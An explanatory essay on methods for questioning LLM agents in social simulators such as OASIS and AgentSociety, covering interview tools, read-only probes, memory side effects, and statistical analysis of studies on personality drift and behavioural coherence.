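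In OASIS, either the model chooses an agent's action or the researcher dictates it, including the text of any post. Researchers start interviews by dictating the action. In CAMEL-AI's tutorial *Interview*, the researcher picks an agent, sets its action to INTERVIEW, writes the question and advances the simulation by one step. The model answers for the agent, and the software saves the question and answer in the database's trace table.

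CAMEL-AI warns researchers to keep INTERVIEW off the list of actions that agents may choose, because agents could otherwise start interviewing each other. Omitting the list does not prevent this, because an agent without one can use every action, according to CAMEL-AI's *Social Agent*. The ready-made lists for Twitter and Reddit in CAMEL-AI's *Actions* are safe, since neither contains INTERVIEW.

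An interview can take place in the same time step as ordinary posts, and one agent can both post and answer a question in a single step. This is convenient but leaves the order of events unclear. If a rival post appears in the same step as the interview, the researcher can't be sure whether the agent saw it before answering. Giving the interview its own step avoids the problem.

### The flat-Earth example

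The tutorial's example is a short argument about the shape of the Earth:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 0 posts "Earth is flat." |
| 2 | Agents 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 act freely |
| 3 | Agent 1 posts "Earth is not flat."; the researcher asks Agent 0 what it thinks about the Earth's shape, and why |
| 4 | Agents 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 act freely |
| 5 | The researcher asks Agent 1 why it believes the Earth is not flat, and Agent 2 for its thoughts on the debate |
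| 6 | Agents 3, 5, 7 and 9 act freely |

The example shows how to call the function, but it would be a poor experiment. The researcher dictated both posts, so they aren't evidence of what Agents 0 and 1 believe. If Agent 0 tells the interviewer that the Earth is round, that answer contradicts its post, but the agent hasn't necessarily changed its mind.

Agent 0 also never gets a free turn. Because OASIS shows agents the recommended posts when they choose an action, Agent 0 has probably read nothing by step 3. Its answer would reflect its profile, the model's general knowledge and perhaps its own post. Of the three agents interviewed, only Agent 2 had a free turn after both posts had appeared.

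CAMEL-AI recommends interviewing after controversial posts, before and after significant events, and at regular intervals. The example doesn't follow this advice. It questions each agent only once, so it can't show a change. Asking Agent 2 the same question before and after step 4 would be a better test, although the agent's answers could still differ by chance.

The advice on wording is to be specific, ask open-ended questions and avoid leading ones such as "Don't you think renewable energy is great?" By that standard, "Why do you believe the Earth is not flat?" is also leading, because it presupposes a belief that Agent 1 got only from the researcher's script. The agent will probably give reasons anyway, much as Choi and colleagues' agents gave personal reasons for missing a party that Isabella had postponed.

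CAMEL-AI also discourages yes-or-no questions as too restrictive. That advice is sensible for exploring opinions, but Stanford's count of agents who had heard about the party needed only a yes or a no from each one. With an open question, whoever reads the answer, rather than the agent, has to decide whether it counts as a yes.

Another suggested question is about the reasoning behind the agent's last post. The answer can be checked against a record, because in Yang and colleagues' design the agent's memory holds its previous actions and the reasons the model generated for them. A match would show that the agent is consistent, but not what caused the post. A dictated post would have no generated reason to compare with the answer.

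### What OASIS stores, and where

Each interview adds a row to the trace table with the agent's ID, the action type, the time, the question, the answer and an interview ID. The researcher can retrieve all the interviews with one database query at the end of the run.

The agent's memory is separate from this table. The `interview_record` setting, off by default, controls whether the software also adds the question and answer to memory. Turning it on makes every interview with that agent a stored probe. This could be useful for imitating a survey panel, whose members remember earlier rounds, but the default is better for most measurements.

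A researcher can quickly check that an installed version behaves as documented by telling an agent an invented word in one interview and asking for it in the next. If the setting is off, the agent shouldn't know the word.

Even then, the interview may not be strictly read-only. The trace table also holds each agent's action history, which the recommendation system analyses when it selects posts, so a researcher should check that the recommendation system ignores the interview rows.

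Interviewing every agent in a very large run takes a lot of tokens and is rarely necessary. CAMEL-AI measured 335,600 input tokens for one step with 100 agents, or about 3,400 per agent. If an interview prompt is about as long, asking a million agents one question takes 3.4 billion tokens. A random sample of 1,000 agents takes 3.4 million and estimates the share who hold a view to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. A sample is much less useful for tracing who told whom, because it would leave out most of the agents who passed the information on.

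### From separate survey and interview tools to ask()

The first AgentSociety, from a group at Tsinghua University, simulates life in a city. Piao, Yan and colleagues describe it in *AgentSociety*, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in a journal in July 2026. They ran more than 10,000 agents through 5 million interactions with each other and their surroundings. They used five topics, including political polarisation, universal basic income and hurricanes, to test how well the simulator supports surveys, interviews and interventions. They report that the outcomes align with real-world experiments. This supports the results as a whole, but individual agents could still have misreported what happened to them.

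AgentSociety had built-in tools for both surveys, which put the same questions to many agents so that their answers are comparable, and interviews, which can explore one agent's reasons. In *Calibrating the Instrument*, Degli Esposti (2026) used the simulator to study how residents of Brescia, Italy, might react to official messages about a contaminated industrial site. He reports bugs in how it extracted agents' responses and undocumented behaviour elsewhere in the software. An extraction bug is particularly harmful in a survey because the saved score may differ from the one the model gave, yet a table of scores would still look normal. Researchers should therefore keep the model's full reply beside each extracted score.

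The developers of AgentSociety now recommend a second version, AgentSociety 2, for new projects. Its surveys and individual questions both use a function called ask(), which the user guide, *Interacting with AgentSociety*, describes as read-only. To run a survey, the researcher's script calls ask() for every agent and every question. One example question in the guide is "How satisfied are you with your current situation? (1-5)". The scale is only part of the question's text, and the example doesn't check whether the reply contains a number from 1 to 5.

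A second function, intervene(), lets the researcher change the simulation, for example by broadcasting a storm warning, making the weather rainy or setting every agent's happiness to 0.8. Separating the two functions improves on a single text channel like Smallville's, where users typed in the same place to question an agent or change its behavior.

Using these functions doesn't guarantee a good comparison. In the guide's example of tracking mood around a new community programme, the researcher first requests "Record everyone's baseline mood" and later asks "How is everyone feeling now?", so a difference between the answers could come from the wording. In another example, the researcher gives one group of ten agents $1,000 a month and a second group nothing, then compares their average happiness after one run of each. As with RecAgent's two branches, one run of each isn't enough to tell how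 much of the difference is due to chance.

### Who answers a question about Agent 1's mood

One of the guide's examples for ask() is "What is Agent 1's current mood?" The software could put this question to Agent 1, which would answer in character, or have another component look up the mood. The mood may well be recorded, since AgentSociety 2's *Using Agents* shows that each agent has its own folder, which can include a file for its emotions.

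The documentation does not make clear which of these happens. Two other questions in the guide ask for a list of all unhappy agents and for the average happiness, and no single agent could answer either from its own experience. A diagram in AgentSociety 2's *Core Concepts* shows ask and intervene requests going to a router, a component that calls the tools of the simulated environment. But the arrow starts at an agent, so it may represent the agent's own requests instead of the researcher's. The AgentSociety 2 reference index lists separate ask() functions for the society, a helper, the agents and the routers.

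The introductory example in AgentSociety 2's *A modern, LLM-native agent simulation platform for social science research* suggests instead that the agent itself answers. The script asks a society with one agent "What's your favorite activity?" and prints the response after the word "Agent", but it would print that label whoever had answered. Most likely, the society's ask() passes the question to the helper, which reads stored data or consults agents as needed.

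The difference can change the result, since an agent answering in character may hide a mood that its emotion file records. If the researcher has just intervened to set every agent's happiness to 0.8, looking up the average would return 0.8, which confirms only that the command worked. An agent answering from its memories might still say that nothing in its life had improved.

A researcher who wants the agent's own view can call the agent's ask() function. This starts the agent's usual reasoning loop, in which the model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues until it has an answer. If the researcher questions the society instead, the message log in Agent 1's folder may help, since a new entry there would show that Agent 1 had taken part.

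### What "read-only" covers

For the society's ask(), read-only means that the question doesn't modify the simulation's state. According to the documentation for the agent's ask(), the read-only setting controls whether the agent may change the environment while answering. When the setting is on, the model can use only tools that read, so an agent that says it will warn its neighbours can't send the warning during the interview.

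This protection depends on the environment's programmer labeling each tool correctly as read-only or not. In AgentSociety 2's *Quick Start*, a tool that gets the weather is labeled read-only, and one that sets an agent's mood isn't. A programmer could easily mislabel a tool with a side effect, such as one that fetches an agent's messages and marks them as read. The router also has an ask() function. Its read-only setting is off by default, according to AgentSociety 2's *Environment Modules*, so a researcher who calls the router directly has to turn it on.

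An unchanged environment doesn't guarantee an unchanged memory. AgentSociety 2 keeps several kinds:

| Store | What goes into it | Could a question end up there? |
|---|---|---|
| Event memory | Facts such as relationships and commitments, which the software saves during simulation steps | Apparently not |
| Short-term thread | Recent tool calls and exchanges with the model | Possibly, because answering uses the same reasoning loop |
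| Longer-term summary | Current task, completed actions and material compressed from the thread | Possibly, if the question was in the thread |

A question about a party could therefore count as read-only under the documented test and still leave the agent thinking about parties in its next step. That depends on how the software treats the thread during an interview, which the documentation doesn't specify.

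An agent's folder holds all of its persistent state, so researchers can check whether a question changed the agent by copying the folder beforehand and comparing the copy with the original afterwards. The comparison should include the logs, where the software saves the thread. If anything relevant has changed, restoring the copy before the next step should undo it. The environment's data needs a separate check.

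A safer approach is to question copies of the agents from the start. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of 50 agents that communicate only through three social media platforms. At scheduled checkpoints, the software archives the agents' complete states. The researchers evaluate the archived agents offline while the original world continues, so their questions can't affect the running agents. This approach requires extra storage, and the researchers must restore each archived agent properly before questioning it.

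No setting prevents a researcher's own script from using interview replies to change the run. In one of AgentSociety 2's examples, the script sends the question "What's happening?" before each step and broadcasts an alert if the reply contains the word "emergency", so even "There is no emergency" would trigger it.

### Scoring is left to the user

CAMEL-AI's OASIS tutorial ends by printing the answers, and AgentSociety 2's survey example leaves the researcher to save them. Neither provides a rule for scoring. If an agent answers that the Earth looks flat from where it is standing, one researcher may label the answer as belief in a flat Earth and another may label it as a joke. Choosing the categories before the run and having two people label the same answers would at least show how often researchers disagree.

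Some studies built on these simulators rely more on what agents do than on interviews. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses a modified OASIS to study how agents react to posts under different interventions. The agents can only like, comment, repost and follow, and these actions all leave a record without an interview.

Degli Esposti tested whether survey answers from simulated people reliably follow a known pattern. After his experience in Brescia, he invented a town called Montelago with 120 residents, 40 each with low, medium and high trust in the local authorities. He did not give the model the trust scores. Each resident received either one of six versions of a message about the water network, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, or a placebo message on an unrelated subject, and then answered a survey. He repeated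 this until every resident had answered the survey after each of the seven messages.

He fixed seven criteria in advance, including that the answers reflect the hidden trust scores, stay stable when he repeated the survey, and follow the intended order of the messages. The answers met all seven at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's output is). One message meant to be weakly positive lowered trust, apparently because its text focused on unresolved problems. Rewriting it restored the expected order. This is a sensible way to calibrate a survey, but rewriting a message after seeing the answers makes the final order weaker evidence.

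The Montelago residents never met each other, and the experiment didn't use AgentSociety's reasoning loop. Degli Esposti had found that with some models, a loop of this kind needed 80 to 100 calls per agent in each condition, compared with 13 for the DeepSeek model the developers had used. With 120 residents and seven conditions, the total would be about 11,000 calls with the DeepSeek model and as many as 84,000 with the others. His results therefore support the survey method in a simple setting, but they don't validate AgentSociety's own tools.

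Two other simulation studies offer scoring ideas that would work with either simulator. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), agents rate their agreement with political statements from -3 to +3. They also rate a neutral statement, which the study excludes from its measures of polarisation and uses to detect general habits of answering. For example, making the agents more agreeable caused their opinions to converge. If their ratings of the neutral statement had moved in the same way, the likely cause would have been a greater readiness to agree with anything.

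*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) asks agents questions at every step, such as how optimistic they are about AI on a scale of 1 to 10. It averages each agent's answers over the run and uses the standard deviation of those averages to measure how much agents differ. This measure doesn't capture change over time. An agent that moves steadily from 2 to 8 has the same average as one that always answers 5.

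A high score on this measure also doesn't make the answers true. The easiest of the study's five questions to check is whether the agent has posted or boosted content claiming that a household item causes health problems, because the log of posts contains the answer. Another question is whether the agent has held back an opinion for fear of how others would react. The log can't confirm this, because an agent that kept quiet out of fear leaves the same record as one that had nothing to say.

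## SocCogEval: probing identical agents with and without interaction

RecAgent's agents drifted towards similar scores for a film, but Wang and colleagues had no run without conversation to compare them with. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) makes that kind of comparison with a personality questionnaire. Its SocCogEval test questions identical agents before and after 30 rounds of conversation, and puts the same questions to matching agents that never talk.

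Earlier claims that agents change each other often lacked such a comparison. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents without memories or personalities on a grid to move about and exchange messages for 100 steps. At the start, nine agents tested as one Myers-Briggs personality type and the tenth as another. By the end, the ten agents covered five of the test's 16 types. Takata and colleagues attribute the change to interaction, but the agents also rewrote their own memories at every step, and the study has no control run with messages switched off. Two agents that apparently never came within range of the others also changed type.

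### Eight copies of one model

Each SocCogEval run has eight agents copied from one model, which is Qwen3-122B-FP8 in the main experiment. The agents have the same standing instructions and settings. At the start, they can differ only in their private briefs, which are short documents about the decision they have to make.

In the Greenfield scenario, the agents sit on a committee that divides a $10 million community grant between education, healthcare, green spaces, infrastructure and economic development. Brief A presents data that favour education, and Brief B data on wellbeing, green space and mental health. In Riverton, a manufacturing and technology firm has $5 million to spend on adapting to AI. Brief A stresses efficiency and technology, and Brief B stresses training and support for employees.

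In the main condition, the four agents with Brief A talk only to each other, and so do the four with Brief B. In each of the 30 rounds, the software forms four random pairs, and each pair exchanges six turns. The software then extracts a structured memory from the conversations for use in the next round.

Every five rounds, the researchers use read-only probes to ask the agents what they believe about the budget and what their group agrees on. One Riverton agent advocated a "Foundational First" plan at round 5. At round 30 it called the 20% for employee support a "Human Readiness Shield", and its final allocation gave employee support that share.

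Each agent also fills in the BFI-10, a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory, before the first round and after the last. The agent rates statements such as "I see myself as someone who is reserved" from 1 to 5, with two statements for each of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. None of the statements concerns budgets, so a changed rating isn't simply a changed opinion about the grant. No judge has to interpret the answers, because the agent returns only numbers.

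### Six conditions

Zheng and colleagues varied the briefs and the conversations separately:

| Condition | Briefs | What happens between questionnaires | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, Greenfield | Mean drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A for everyone | All eight agents can talk | 7 | – | – |
| C2 | A for half, B for half | Agents talk within their group of four | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
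| C3 | None | Agents talk within their group of four | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| C4 | A for half, B for half | Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| C5 | None | Nothing | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| C6 | A for half, B for half | Each agent writes alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |

The values for C3 and C5 follow from the published differences between conditions. C1 is an open network included for reference. It differs from C2 in both its briefs and its network, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the briefs from that of the network.

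Drift measures how far an agent's trait scores moved between the two questionnaires, whatever the direction:

$$D=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} d_i, \qquad d_i=\sum_{f=1}^{5}\left|b_{if}-a_{if}\right|$$

Here $a_{if}$ and $b_{if}$ are agent $i$'s scores on trait $f$ in the first and second questionnaires, $d_i$ is that agent's drift, and $D$ is the average drift of the eight agents in a run. Each trait score is the mean of two ratings. Before averaging, the researchers reverse the ratings of statements that describe the opposite of the trait, such as "reserved" for extraversion. The agent with the "Human Readiness Shield" went from 3.5 to 2.5 on extraversion and from 4 to 3.5 on agreeableness, and its other scores stayed the same, so its drift was 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The agent with the same position and brief in C4 gave identical answers both times, so its drift was 0.

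Most C4 agents were less steady than that one. The researchers ran the questionnaire at a temperature of 0.7, so the model could give different ratings to the same question. Because the formula ignores the direction of a change, these random changes never cancel out. C4 agents drifted by more than 0.7 on average even though nothing had happened to them. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), human participants' scores stayed very stable when they repeated a personality test, while the models' scores varied.

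The main contrast subtracts the average drift in C4 from the average drift in C2. The difference is +0.917 in Greenfield and +0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 rating points per trait. Moving one rating by one point changes a trait score by half a point, so the extra drift equals moving about two of the ten ratings by one point each.

To isolate the effect of the brief, Zheng and colleagues also compare C4, where agents have briefs, with C5, where they don't. They find somewhat less drift in C4 and conclude that interaction, not the brief, drives the change. But C4 agents received the same prompt before and after, so a brief that made the model sound more anxious would have done so both times and produced no drift. The comparison shows only whether briefs make repeated answers more or less variable. Comparing C2 with C4 avoids this problem because agents in both conditions have the same briefs.

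### Why a run counts once

Eight runs of C2 produce 64 pairs of questionnaires, but the pairs aren't independent because agents in the same group talk to each other. If one agent coins a phrase in round 3, the phrase can reach its three partners and influence all four sets of answers.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a million data packets from a single network simulation, which amount to one experimental unit observed a million times. The guide recommends summarising each independent run by one number. In SocCogEval that number is $D$, so the main comparison in each scenario has 13 observations, eight from C2 and five from C4.

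Counting agents separately leaves the estimated difference unchanged but exaggerates how certain it is. In Riverton, the difference between C2 and C5 has a p-value of 0.002 when each agent counts once, but 0.0545 when each run counts once, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

By the same rule, Stanford's count of agents who knew about the party is a single observation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 independent runs of a simulated technology forum with the same parameters and different random seeds, enough to show how much the results vary between runs.

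### Counting the labellings

With one number per run, Zheng and colleagues could use an exact permutation test, which follows the same logic as comparing repeated continuations of RecAgent's two branches. If interaction made no difference, any eight of the 13 run averages could equally well have carried the C2 label. The number of ways to assign the labels is

$$\binom{13}{5}=\frac{13!}{5!\,8!}=1{,}287$$

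The p-value is the share of these labellings in which the two conditions differ, in either direction, by at least as much as they did in the actual data.

In Greenfield, the lowest C2 average (1.375) is above the highest C4 average (1.1875). No other labelling produces such a large gap, so p = 1/1,287 (0.0008), the smallest value this design allows.

In Riverton, one C2 run and one C4 run tie at 0.9375, so swapping their labels gives the same gap. Three more labellings assign the C4 label to five of the six highest averages and give a gap at least as large in the opposite direction. Including the real labelling, 5 of the 1,287 labellings give a gap at least as large as the real one, a proportion of 0.0039.

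Smaller experiments can't reach p-values that low. With three runs against three, there are only 20 ways to label the runs, and each has a mirror image with the same gap reversed, so even perfect separation gives p = 2/20 = 0.10. This limit applied to a check on the memory software, in which the researchers replaced the structured memory with verbatim excerpts from the conversations. In both scenarios, every run with interaction had more drift than every C5 run, but p was 0.10.

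### Questioning saved states again

A larger drift could simply mean that long conversations make the model's ratings more erratic. To test this, Zheng and colleagues returned to the saved states of the C2 and C4 agents and repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, where the model picks its most probable answer. They didn't need to simulate new conversations.

The difference between C2 and C4 was now +1.227 in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and +1.094 in Riverton (p = 0.0031), so random sampling can't explain the result. The difference probably grew because noise adds less drift when an agent's answers have really moved, since it sometimes pushes them back. Subtracting C4's drift at the higher temperature therefore removed too much.

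However, C4's drift at temperature zero is zero by construction, because an identical prompt gives an identical answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly attributes near-perfect consistency at this setting to the way the model picks its words. A C2 agent's second prompt contains 30 rounds of history, and adding any text, even irrelevant text, might turn a 3 into a 4. The new questionnaires show that the histories changed the answers, but not which feature of them did so. They also reuse the original conversations, so they aren't an independent replication.

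The direction of the changes is more informative. Compared with C4, Greenfield's agents became more extraverted (+0.30) and more neurotic (+0.36) in all eight runs. Riverton's agents became less agreeable in all eight (−0.26) and less open in seven (−0.36). Erratic answers would not shift so consistently. But different traits shifted in the two scenarios, so the answers seem to reflect what the agents had been discussing more than any general effect of interaction. The researchers did not correct for the number of traits they examined, so the smaller shifts deserve less confidence.

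### Agents that wrote alone

Condition C6 tests whether agents drift without a partner. Each agent receives its usual brief and writes privately for 30 rounds. In every round it reasons about the budget, reconsiders that reasoning from another angle, and sets out its best current allocation. The instructions forbid it to address, quote or imagine anyone else. The eight agents each write three texts a round, producing 720 texts, matching the number of conversational turns in C2.

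These agents also drifted, by 0.688 more than C4 in Greenfield (p = 0.0159) and 0.713 more in Riverton (p = 0.0079). This is about three quarters of the effect in C2.

The remaining gap between social and solo histories was 0.230 in Greenfield (p = 0.143) and 0.200 in Riverton (p = 0.392), and neither was significant. The 95% intervals run from −0.03 to 0.48 and from −0.10 to 0.51, so conversation may add nothing or a good deal. A standard power calculation from the published run averages suggests that reliably detecting gaps of this size would take about 20 runs of each condition in Greenfield and 40 in Riverton.

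Zheng and colleagues write that solo generation reproduces "part of" the shift and that social interaction remains highest. Both statements are true but understate the importance of the control. The experiment gives strong evidence that a long history of text changes an agent's answers to unrelated questions, but only weak evidence that the text has to come from a conversation. If an agent's own writing is enough, stored answers to an interviewer could plausibly have a similar effect.

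The social and solo histories also differ in ways that couldn't be matched. The researchers didn't save token counts for the C2 conversations, so the social histories may have been longer or shorter than the solo ones. They also didn't repeat the C6 questionnaires at temperature zero, which would have compared social with solo writing without sampling noise.

Research on models without a simulated society supports the idea that text alone can cause much of the change seen in agents. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on political questions before and after they read long documents. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%, without anyone arguing with them. When the models looked for material themselves, the shifts ranged from 1.7% to 10.8%. The agents in Takata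 and colleagues' experiment also accumulated text of their own, which may have produced some of their new personality types.

### Drift without dependence

The solo control also complicates the claim in the paper's title that interaction breaks independence. A C6 agent drifts even though it reads nothing from other agents, so drift alone isn't enough to show that agents have become dependent on each other.

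A more direct measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 0 when agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs. With eight agents per run, the design effect is 1 + 7 × ICC, with negative ICCs set to zero. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Zheng and colleagues report design effects of up to 1.91 as a reason not to treat agents as independent observations.

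That highest figure, an ICC of 0.129, comes from C4 in Greenfield, where the agents never talked, compared with −0.079 in C2. In Riverton the ICC was 0.043 without conversation and 0.034 with it. These estimates come from five to eight runs each and are probably mostly noise, but they give no sign that conversation made agents more alike in how much they drifted. Agents might still resemble each other in the direction of their drift, which these estimates don't measure.

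The belief probes provide better evidence of dependence. For each pair of agents, the researchers measured the share of words their answers had in common, then subtracted the average for pairs in different groups from the average for pairs in the same group. In Greenfield, this difference rose from 0.059 at round 5 to 0.087 at round 30 in C2, but went from 0.026 to 0.024 among solo writers. In Riverton, it rose from 0.040 to 0.067 in C2 and fell from 0.020 to 0.004 among solo writers. Agents evidently come to phrase things like their partners only when they talk to them. Some of this similarity is shared vocabulary rather than shared belief, and the researchers devised the measure after the runs, partly because only 14% of the answers stated all five budget shares.

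Agents also learned something about each other. When C2 agents in Greenfield predicted how another agent would divide the budget, they were off by 4.2 percentage points per category for a member of their own group and by 7.1 for an outsider. But they had talked only to their own group, so the difference may reflect access to information rather than skill at understanding others. The paper also calculates the very small p-values for this result as if all 64 agents were independent, which breaks its own rule.

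The argument for counting runs therefore rests mainly on the design. Agents that talk can influence each other, and a researcher can't know beforehand how much they will.

### What ten ratings measure in a language model

Psychologists developed the BFI-10 for people, and a model may already know how it works. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including a 44-item version of the Big Five Inventory. The models averaged 0.94 out of 1 at matching statements to the traits they measure, while guessing on the Big Five would score 0.2. GPT-5 could also pick answers that came within 0.1 points of a requested score. So when an agent rates itself as less agreeable after 30 rounds of argument, the model may be choosing a rating that suits the committee member it has been playing.

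Zheng and colleagues accept this kind of reading: they describe drift as a change in the model's answers in a given role and don't claim to have found human-like traits. *From Prompts to Constructs* uses a more critical phrase, "prompt archaeology", for the possibility that personality questions only uncover which parts of a prompt trigger regular patterns of answers. Whether the ratings predict conduct is a separate question. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Big Five ratings did not predict conduct in 11 models.

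Other experiments show that results depend heavily on the prompt. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), models had stable personality scores under neutral conditions, but the scores shifted when the prompt described a location or an event. For AutoGen, a system for building teams of agents, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

An assigned character may limit such changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that models playing a persona barely changed their self-reports between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, and that the choice of persona explained about 91% of the variance in them. SocCogEval's agents start with no character beyond the brief, whereas Smallville's have a name, traits, an occupation and a past. Agents like Smallville's might therefore drift less on a personality questionnaire, although 18 turns is a much shorter history than 30 rounds.

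### The other probes and the choice of a main result

Two further probes showed larger differences in Riverton than in Greenfield. The conformity probe measures how often an agent switches to the majority's answer on 15 questions, as in Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. Interaction made almost no difference in Greenfield (−0.5 percentage points compared with C4) but reduced conformity by 7.2 points in Riverton. The consistency probe measures how much the wording of an agent's answers overlaps across three versions of the same question about its final position. Overlap didn't change in Greenfield and rose by 0.051 in Riverton. This probe concerns the budget, so it can't show that an effect has spread to unrelated topics.

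Zheng and colleagues suggest that a workplace story makes agents identify more strongly with the group than a community grant does. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it isn't obvious why stronger identification would make agents yield to a majority less often.

Because the results are uneven, it matters when the researchers chose the questionnaire as their main outcome. They call it the primary measure in the paper but did not preregister that choice, that is, they did not publicly commit to it before collecting the data. If they had picked the best-looking of several probes afterwards, the p-values would be too small. The main contrast remains significant after a simple correction for this. Multiplying the p-values by six, for three probes in two scenarios, gives 0.005 and 0.023.

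A correction can't account for every decision that might have gone differently, such as how to score drift or which conditions to compare. The analysis did change, from counting agents separately to the stricter run-level tests that now support the main claim. The solo control is better documented, because the researchers fixed its design on 25 July 2026 and recorded later changes before they looked at the outcomes. A preregistered repeat should name C2 versus C6 as its main test, because that comparison leaves the role of conversation unsettled.

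### Results on other models

Zheng and colleagues first repeated C2 and C4 on five other models, with three runs of each. All five showed more drift with interaction when averaged over the two scenarios. If each model were equally likely to show more or less drift, this would happen one time in 32 (p = 0.031). The test is one-sided and ignores the size of the effect, which ranged from +0.09 to +3.13.

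They then ran the full design of eight runs against five on a second set of five models, two of them from the first set. The table gives the difference in drift between C2 and C4, using the larger experiment where there is one.

| Model | Runs of C2 and C4 | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-122B-FP8 (main model) | 8 and 5 | +0.92 (p = 0.0008) | +0.91 (p = 0.0039) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 and 5 | +1.65 (p = 0.0008) | +1.29 (p = 0.0008) |
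| Seed-2.0-mini | 8 and 5 | +0.63 (p = 0.0008) | +0.84 (p = 0.0008) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8 and 5 | +0.53 (p = 0.11) | +1.13 (p = 0.0008) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 and 5 | +0.11 (p = 0.11) | +0.00 (p = 1.00) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 8 and 5 | +0.11 (p = 0.81) | +0.30 (p = 0.48) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3 and 3 | +3.17 | +3.08 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 and 3 | +0.94 | +1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 and 3 | +0.29 | −0.04 |

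The effect clearly occurs in more than one model, but its size varies too much for a researcher to apply one model's figure to another. The DeepSeek-V3 row is particularly uncertain because the records give different model names for the runs with and without interaction. None of these models has a solo control, so the question about conversation is open for all of them.

The two weakest results in the larger experiment mean different things. GLM-4.7-Flash's ratings drifted by 4.85 on an identical prompt, close to the 5.67 expected from random ratings, so an effect of conversation would be very hard to see. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings drifted by only 0.55 in the same check, and the 95% interval for its Riverton result runs from −0.14 to +0.14, which is good evidence that 30 rounds of conversation hardly changed its ratings there. Choi and colleagues ran their version of Smallville on the same model,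 and their agents cancelled plans and stayed at home after reading about swine flu. Steady ratings on a personality questionnaire therefore don't mean that a model's agents are hard to influence.

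## Do an agent's answers predict what it does?

A personality rating is a weak predictor of what an agent does, because an agent that calls itself reserved could still do almost anything about a budget or a party. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test, which they call Latent Profiling. They asked agents what they thought about a topic, had them discuss it in pairs, and checked whether the discussions went as the answers implied. They consider an agent behaviourally coherent if its conduct follows from its own survey answers in the way that theories of human behaviour predict.

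### From survey to conversation

The nine topics range from taxes and immigration to whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi. For each topic, the researchers created 4,800 agents, covering every combination of region, age group, gender, type of area, education and prompt addition. Of the five additions to the prompt, one is blank, two hint at a view ("You drink Pepsi"), and two state it outright ("You like Pepsi and abhor Coca-Cola").

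Each agent then answered a short survey alone. It rated its agreement with a statement, such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society", from 1 to 5, and this rating was its preference. It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it, and each "yes" added a point to its openness score.

The researchers then paired agents with different combinations of preference, openness and added prompt. One agent opened by asking whether the other agreed with the statement, and each had up to five turns. The agents kept their personas, but their prompts did not include the survey answers, so the survey could not influence the conversation. After every turn, another model, Qwen3-32B, rated how much the two agreed with each other, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and only the last rating counted.

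### Six tests on nine models

Mooney and colleagues derived six expectations from research on human attitudes and persuasion and tested them on nine open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The middle column shows the results for Gemma-3-12B, the largest of the nine.

| Expectation | Result for Gemma-3-12B | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement falls as preferences diverge | Fell from 3.76 for identical preferences to 1.90 for opposite ones | 5 of 9 |
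| 2. Telling both agents to take a firm stance raises agreement between allies and lowers it between opponents | Rose by 0.48 between allies, but also by 0.20 between opponents | 1 of 9 |
| 3. A shared dislike unites agents as much as a shared liking | 2.6 for shared dislike, 4.8 for shared liking | 0 of 9 |
| 4. The topic makes no difference when preferences are identical | Shifted agreement by up to 0.71 | 0 of 9 |
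| 5. More open pairs agree more | They did | 7 of 9 |
| 6. Among opponents, the least open pairs agree least | They agreed most | 1 of 9 |

Mooney and colleagues call tests 1 and 5 surface tests and the other four in-depth tests. No model passed more than one in-depth test. The two smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B, failed all six tests.

The pass counts exaggerate the contrast, because the surface tests are much easier to pass. They require only a correlation in the right direction with p < 0.01, which even a weak relationship can achieve with enough conversations. But a model passes Test 4 only if there is no significant difference between topics, so collecting more conversations makes it harder to pass. Test 6 requires the least open pairs to agree significantly less than every other group. The size and direction of the effects are therefore more informative than the counts.

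### A pair that should have disagreed

In one of the published conversations, two men discuss whether beaches are better than mountains. In the survey, the first man rated that statement 1 and the second rated it 5, the largest possible gap. Pairs with that gap averaged 1.90 for agreement. Both men scored 9 for openness, so we might expect their agreement to be slightly above that average.

The first man said he would rather be in the mountains because of the crisp air. The second replied that he liked both, "but the mountains are where I'm from", then said on his next turn that mountains were more his thing. The judge gave ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5.

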